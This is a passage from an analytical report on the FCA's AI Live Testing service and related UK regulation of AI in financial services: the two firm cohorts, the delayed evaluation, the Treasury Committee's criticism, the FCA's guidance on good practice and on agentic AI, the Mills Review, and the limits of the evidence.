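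Six months is also a short time for judging loans, because many borrowers who eventually default will still be paying at that point. The FCA's list of possible measures includes default rates in good and bad economic times, but a single cohort is very unlikely to span both. The revised terms allow a test to last until there is enough data, but they require every test to finish in time for the FCA's evaluation report.

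### What respondents doubted

The FCA received 67 responses to its proposal, 52 from unregulated organisations and 15 from regulated firms. The unregulated group included universities and civil society organisations, but also start-ups, consultancies and technology companies that might win business if banks used more AI. Their support is therefore weaker evidence of demand than the total suggests. Respondents generally welcomed the plan, and many of their doubts were more about AI in finance than about the service. The FCA summarised these views without endorsing them, so readers have to look for its answers in the later terms and its officials' writing.

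Respondents worried that firms could not explain how some models reach their decisions. Some argued that reliably good results might be enough without a step-by-step explanation. The FCA has said it will explore this idea, which it calls "output-driven validation". It has not said when good results would be enough. This probably depends on the use. For example, a fraud filter that works well may need less explanation than a model that refuses someone a mortgage.

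Validation, or checking that a model does what it should, raised the most practical questions. Almost all respondents pointed out that AI systems can give different answers to the same question. Firms didn't know whether 90% accuracy was enough or they needed 95%, or whether a model had to beat a human or only match one. A few warned that AI agents increasingly work in chains, so testing each one separately may miss faults in how they interact. In the validation stage, each firm decides on its own measures with expert help, but the programme's terms set no common standard that a firm outside it could use.

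Many AI models come from suppliers that won't disclose their training data, known biases or error rates, or that update the model without telling the customer. Respondents said some firms therefore used only models they had built themselves. Under the final design, firms discuss outsourcing during discovery, and suppliers of important models can apply to take part. But the terms don't require a supplier to disclose anything to a bank that uses its model, and they don't specify what the bank should do if the supplier refuses.

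A few respondents said that nobody knew what "reasonable steps", the standard for senior managers' liability, meant for AI, so managers feared personal consequences and held back. The FCA had excluded corporate governance questions from the service in April 2025, but the revised terms cover governance and accountability, which is a real improvement for participating firms. A manager could leave with a record of sensible precautions and perhaps individual guidance, but the terms still don't define "reasonable steps".

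Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep the tests separate from its supervision of firms. A firm will be less frank about a failure if it expects its supervisor to find out. Towers and Mueller wrote that the service was not "an enforcement or supervisory function", but the revised terms don't say whether the testing team may pass on what it learns. A few firms asked for a safe harbour, under which firms that disclosed failures would receive proportionate regulatory comfort. The terms don't include one, and Rathi's public remarks about tolerating some errors don't offer the same protection.

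### The two cohorts

The FCA opened applications on 9 July 2025 and extended the deadline from 5 to 15 September. The FCA (2025) said in a freedom of information response that it had received 52 applications. Seventeen came from makers of compliance technology and 14 from firms in investment advice and distribution. Digital lenders and insurers submitted four each.

Seven firms, about 13% of the applicants, won places: NatWest, Santander, Monzo, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl (FCA, 2025). Work with the cohort began in October, but the announcement came on 3 December, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulator FCA Launches Supervised AI Trials for Banks*. Three of the seven are banks, although only three of the 52 applications came under a banking heading. Applicants chose their own headings, so other banks may have applied under different ones.

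The firms were testing AI to give financial advice, handle complaints, engage with customers, and help people resolve debts and make decisions about spending and saving. The FCA did not say which firm was testing which use, so it is hard to tell how risky any of the tests were. A chatbot that sorts complaints can do much less damage than one that tells people where to invest.

The FCA moved the second cohort's deadline from 2 to 24 March 2026. It planned to start testing in late April (FCA, 2026) and chose eight firms: Barclays, UBS, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), Coadjute, Palindrome and Aereve (FCA, 2026). Scottish Widows was also in the first cohort, so the two cohorts together cover 14 firms. The FCA's innovation figures for 2025/26 give application numbers for several other services but not for AI Live Testing, so it is unclear whether demand rose.

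The second cohort's uses of AI include support for investment decisions, credit score insights for consumers, payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering and checking customers' identities. Some firms use small language models or neurosymbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules. Neurosymbolic AI could be easier to explain, because people can read the rules even if they cannot follow the rest of the system.

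Rusu (2026) announced the cohort in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* and described its members as "established firms". She also said firms had told the FCA that the AI Lab had helped them cut development from a year to three months. She meant the Lab as a whole and didn't name the firms, so this is weak evidence about live testing. The FCA's announcements of the two cohorts include no error rates, customer outcomes or examples of tests that firms had to stop. They also don't say whether any firm received a waiver or individual guidance, so outsiders can't judge how much the promise of regulatory comfort has helped firms.

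### The evaluation date

In April 2025 the FCA proposed to publish an evaluation of AI Live Testing in spring 2026. That schedule was tight, because the FCA also expected the service to start in summer 2025 and run for about 12 months. By September 2025 it was promising a report at the end of the 12 months. In January 2026 it extended the pilot because live testing can take months, and moved the report to the end of 2026.

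In April 2026, the FCA moved the evaluation date again, announcing that testing would finish by the end of the year and the evaluation would follow in the first quarter of 2027, about a year later than first planned. *FS25/5* (2025), a web page the FCA has since updated, gives the same date.

A delay is better than a report based on half-finished tests, but other firms have had to wait for the lessons. In April 2025 the FCA also promised interim findings. The nearest equivalent so far is its October 2026 publication on good and poor practice, which draws partly on AI Live Testing and came out before the second cohort was due to finish.

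The FCA will use the evaluation to help decide whether to make the service permanent. The FCA's proposed measures of success include the number of firms that applied and completed tests, the types of model, their uses, any measurable effect on the market, and evidence of good outcomes for consumers and markets. The number of firms and the types of model will be easy to report but won't show whether the service made AI safer. To judge that, the FCA would need to know what the firms changed because of the tests. As with the Digital Sandbox pilots, it has not proposed a comparison with similar firms outside the programme.

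## What the tests have taught, and whether firms have enough guidance

### From a few dozen firms to 50,000

Fewer than 60 organisations have won places in the Supercharged Sandbox or AI Live Testing, so most of the roughly 50,000 firms that the FCA regulates can learn from the tests only second-hand. Some lessons will stay with the participants. If the FCA gives one bank individual guidance about its chatbot, a rival with the same question still has to ask the FCA itself.

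To spread the more general lessons, the FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice and has opened a public collection of AI uses. Its supervisors can also use what they learn from one firm in their conversations with others. The evaluation of AI Live Testing should add to these lessons in early 2027.

### The Treasury Committee's complaint

Much of the pressure for clearer guidance came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators. The committee opened an inquiry in February 2025 and received 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six major AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). It published its findings on 20 January 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*.

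The MPs concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Sagar's *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks* (2026) reported the committee's finding that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, with insurers and international banks furthest ahead. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) summarised the potential harms the committee listed: opaque decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, unregulated financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT, and more fraud.

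This evidence shows that many firms and customers are exposed to AI, but not how many customers it has harmed. The 75% figure matches the FCA and Bank survey in which most uses were internal, so it probably includes banks that use AI only to summarise paperwork. Still, a regulator that waited for a count of harmed customers would be doing what the committee criticised.

"Wait and see" is a reasonable description of the FCA's approach to firms outside its programmes. A lender that wasn't taking part had the same rules as before and very little new help in applying them to AI. The phrase is a little unfair to the FCA's work as a whole, because by then it had seven firms in live testing and was about to hold its first sandbox showcase.

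The committee made three main requests:

- **Guidance.** It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee, as Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported.
- **Stress tests.** It wanted the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific tests to prepare firms for market shocks that automated systems set off.
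- **Critical suppliers.** It wanted the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies under the Critical Third Parties regime. A year after the regime began, the Treasury had not yet designated anyone.

A stress test would reveal problems that AI Live Testing can't. Suppose regulators ask 20 banks what they would do if the company behind their chatbots went offline for two days. Each might plan to send customers to an outside call centre, and all 20 might name the same one. That plan would work for a single bank, but the call centre couldn't serve all 20 at once. The regulators would discover this only by putting the same scenario to all the banks and combining their answers.

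### What the authorities did next

The committee published the responses to its report on 16 April 2026. The FCA promised further guidance but still held that AI does not need its own rules. On 14 May it reopened the AI Input Zone to collect examples of good and poor practice. Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) noted that on 15 May the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience.

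That statement addresses a real danger to the whole system, since powerful models can help attackers as well as defenders. But it is not a substitute for a stress test, because good cyber defences won't stop banks' trading agents from all selling at once.

### The October publication

The FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* on 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. It drew its examples from the AI Lab, its supervision of firms and its wider contact with the industry. Using all three is sensible because firms that volunteer for a test are unlikely to show the regulator their worst practices.

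In an analysis carried by LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins says the examples cover three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running when something breaks). On resilience, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA sees a risk of firms depending too heavily on their AI suppliers.

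In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone concluded from the FCA paper that insurers will need different controls for different uses of AI. He thought the paper's examples mattered most where AI informs decisions with large financial consequences for customers. A firm that applies the same controls to every use will probably be too strict with internal notes or too lax with claims decisions.

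Examples are easier to use than principles, but they leave many cases unresolved. Suppose the FCA praised an insurer for having a person review every claim that its AI system rejects. An insurer whose staff review one rejection in ten would learn that it could do better, but not whether it was breaking the Consumer Duty. An example of poor practice helps more because it shows firms something to stop doing, but most firms will be somewhere between the good example and the bad one.

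### Its legal standing

The publication creates no new duties. Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted in June that it would not be binding but would influence what supervisors ask, and that boards and compliance teams would treat it as a reference point. Latham & Watkins now advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. A firm may legally ignore the examples, but it would be unwise to do so without a reason it could explain to its supervisor.

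Firms get some protection from following the FCA's published examples. The FCA's Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual says the regulator will not take action over behaviour it considers in line with its guidance, or with other material it has published to support its rules, as they stood at the time. That is a firmer commitment than Rathi's remarks about tolerating mistakes. But the FCA decides whether the behaviour was in line, and a firm whose case differs from the published example may not be covered.

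Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers had warned the regulator had detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies and was poised to act through supervision and enforcement. The prediction comes from lawyers, who sell advice on such matters, not from the FCA. If the number is right, ordinary supervision has found problems at more than three times as many firms as the AI Lab's two main testing services have accepted.

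### Does it answer the committee?

The publication meets the committee's deadline, and its sections on the Consumer Duty and on governance and accountability address the two halves of the request for guidance. But the committee asked for guidance that was both comprehensive and practical, and a collection of examples can't be comprehensive. Senior managers can use it to see what careful firms do. To know whether they understand a model well enough, they would need something closer to a standard, perhaps one that requires more understanding of models that could cause more harm.

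Firms disagree about how much more guidance they want. TheCityUK, an industry body, said in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members needed clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses, especially where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated. Some members wanted non-binding, scenario-based examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only problems that it had clearly defined and had evidence for. The second group's caution is understandable, since every published example gives supervisors something else to ask firms about.

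Firms also have to read the FCA's material alongside that of other bodies. Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material relevant to AI in finance within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. A large bank can pay someone to reconcile the material, but a small broker might find one worked example agreed by several regulators more useful than another publication from any of them.

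### Separate guidance for AI agents

In late November the FCA added a page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some agentic AI products may need FCA authorisation at launch, while others may need it later as they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. O’Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wants such agents to have clear limits.

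An assistant that compares savings accounts might need no authorisation. If its developer later lets it open accounts and transfer money, the assistant could be carrying out regulated activities, even though its users see only a small update. A developer that checks its legal position only at launch would miss the change.

The FCA plans to update this page regularly, which suggests that its guidance can keep up with the technology even if legislation can't.

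### The AI use-case platform

On 19 November 2026 the FCA launched what it called a "world-first platform", which collects real examples of AI in finance so that firms can spot trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). It appears to be the AI in Finance Observatory that the FCA had been planning with the training company CFTE.

FCA and CFTE's *AI in Finance Observatory* set out a plan to gather examples from the AI Lab and the wider industry and classify them consistently. This would help banks compare tools that have different names, since one bank's "virtual assistant" may do the same job as another's "service agent". Examples must have gone beyond the concept stage, so pilots qualify as well as finished products. Organisations register their interest, the Observatory's team reviews what they offer, and contributors choose whether their information is public, anonymous or confidential.

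The platform adds breadth to the October publication, which presents the FCA's own judgement of what firms did well or badly. But like the AI Spotlight, the platform shows firms what others have tried, not whether the FCA approves of it.

It is also likely to collect more successes than failures. Organisations are invited to show "where AI is creating value", and few firms will volunteer examples such as a chatbot they had to switch off. The anonymous option could help. The aviation industry has learned a lot about safety from confidential reports of near misses, and similar reports in finance might teach firms more than examples of working products. The planned Observatory is due to include "lessons learned", but firms are not specifically asked to report failures.

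### What the Mills Review recommended

Sheldon Mills led the Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026, the month of the committee's report, and published in July. According to the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, he set out to explore several plausible futures without claiming to know which would happen, and largely excluded wholesale markets.

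Freshfields (2026) describes the review's central idea as a shift from assistance to delegation. An assistant tells a customer about a better savings rate, whereas an agent with delegated authority moves the money. The review predicts that this shift will strain the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime, the rules on operational resilience, the line between advice and guidance, and the regulatory perimeter (the boundary of the activities the FCA regulates). It recommends adapting the existing framework in a "disciplined and progressive" way.

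A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* lists seven recommendations and says the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months (between October 2026 and January 2027). The Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime stay as they are, although A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. Latham & Watkins reports that the FCA is already building the recommendations into its work.

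The review supports Rathi on the main point because it keeps the rules he relies on. But it also identifies those rules as the ones that will come under strain, which is less reassuring than his claim in April that existing frameworks provide "sufficient oversight". Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, says that as AI starts to act for people, deciding who is responsible becomes both harder and more important.

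Testing can answer only part of that question. A customer's own AI agent, made by a technology company, might misread a bank's terms and move her savings into an account she can't withdraw from for a year. The bank may have tested its systems thoroughly and found that they all worked. Whether the agent's maker owes her anything depends on where the perimeter lies, which the bank's tests can't settle. The perimeter review may matter more to customers like her than another testing cohort would.

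### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the published evidence about the FCA's AI services comes from participants' comments, the FCA's own account, and application numbers, which measure demand but not safety.

The way firms are selected makes the results harder to interpret. Firms volunteer, and the FCA then picks the ones it considers suitable. Those firms are probably more careful than average, or at least more confident that their systems will hold up under inspection. If their products later cause fewer complaints, the tests may be the reason, or the firms might have done just as well without them.

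Economists have tried to deal with this problem for the older Regulatory Sandbox. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors studied whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. Firms entered in groups at different times, so the economists could compare those already inside with those that would join later. The later entrants are a fairer comparison than firms in general because they also applied and won places. The economists also compared participants with similar firms that never entered.

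They found that entering the sandbox increased the capital firms raised by about 15% and their chance of raising any capital by about 50%. The results suggested that the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm and reduced firms' regulatory costs. This is decent evidence that the older sandbox helped start-ups, although firms that entered earlier may have differed from later ones in ways the data didn't capture.

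It is weak evidence that customers benefited. Investors pay for expected profits, which may come from a cheaper and better product or from fees that customers don't notice. A place in the sandbox could attract money in either case. More funding might help customers indirectly by bringing in new competitors, but one would have to check prices, complaints and losses to find out. Funding is also a poor measure for AI Live Testing, because Barclays and Santander do not need a regulator's help to attract investors.

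The FCA could borrow the method and change what it measures. Both of its main AI programmes have far more applicants than places, so it could choose at random among the suitable ones and follow those that missed out. With so few firms, though, chance could still produce a large gap between the two groups. Suppose three of 14 tested firms have a serious AI failure within a year, compared with seven of 14 similar untested firms. If testing had no effect and the ten failures fell at random among the 28 firms, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear nearly one time in four.

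Individual firms could produce better evidence from their thousands of customers. A bank testing a debt chatbot could randomly assign some customers to the chatbot and others to its usual staff, then compare missed payments and complaints after six months. The comparison would show whether the chatbot served customers better or worse than the staff it might replace, though not whether the FCA's involvement had helped. Other banks considering a similar system could use the result.
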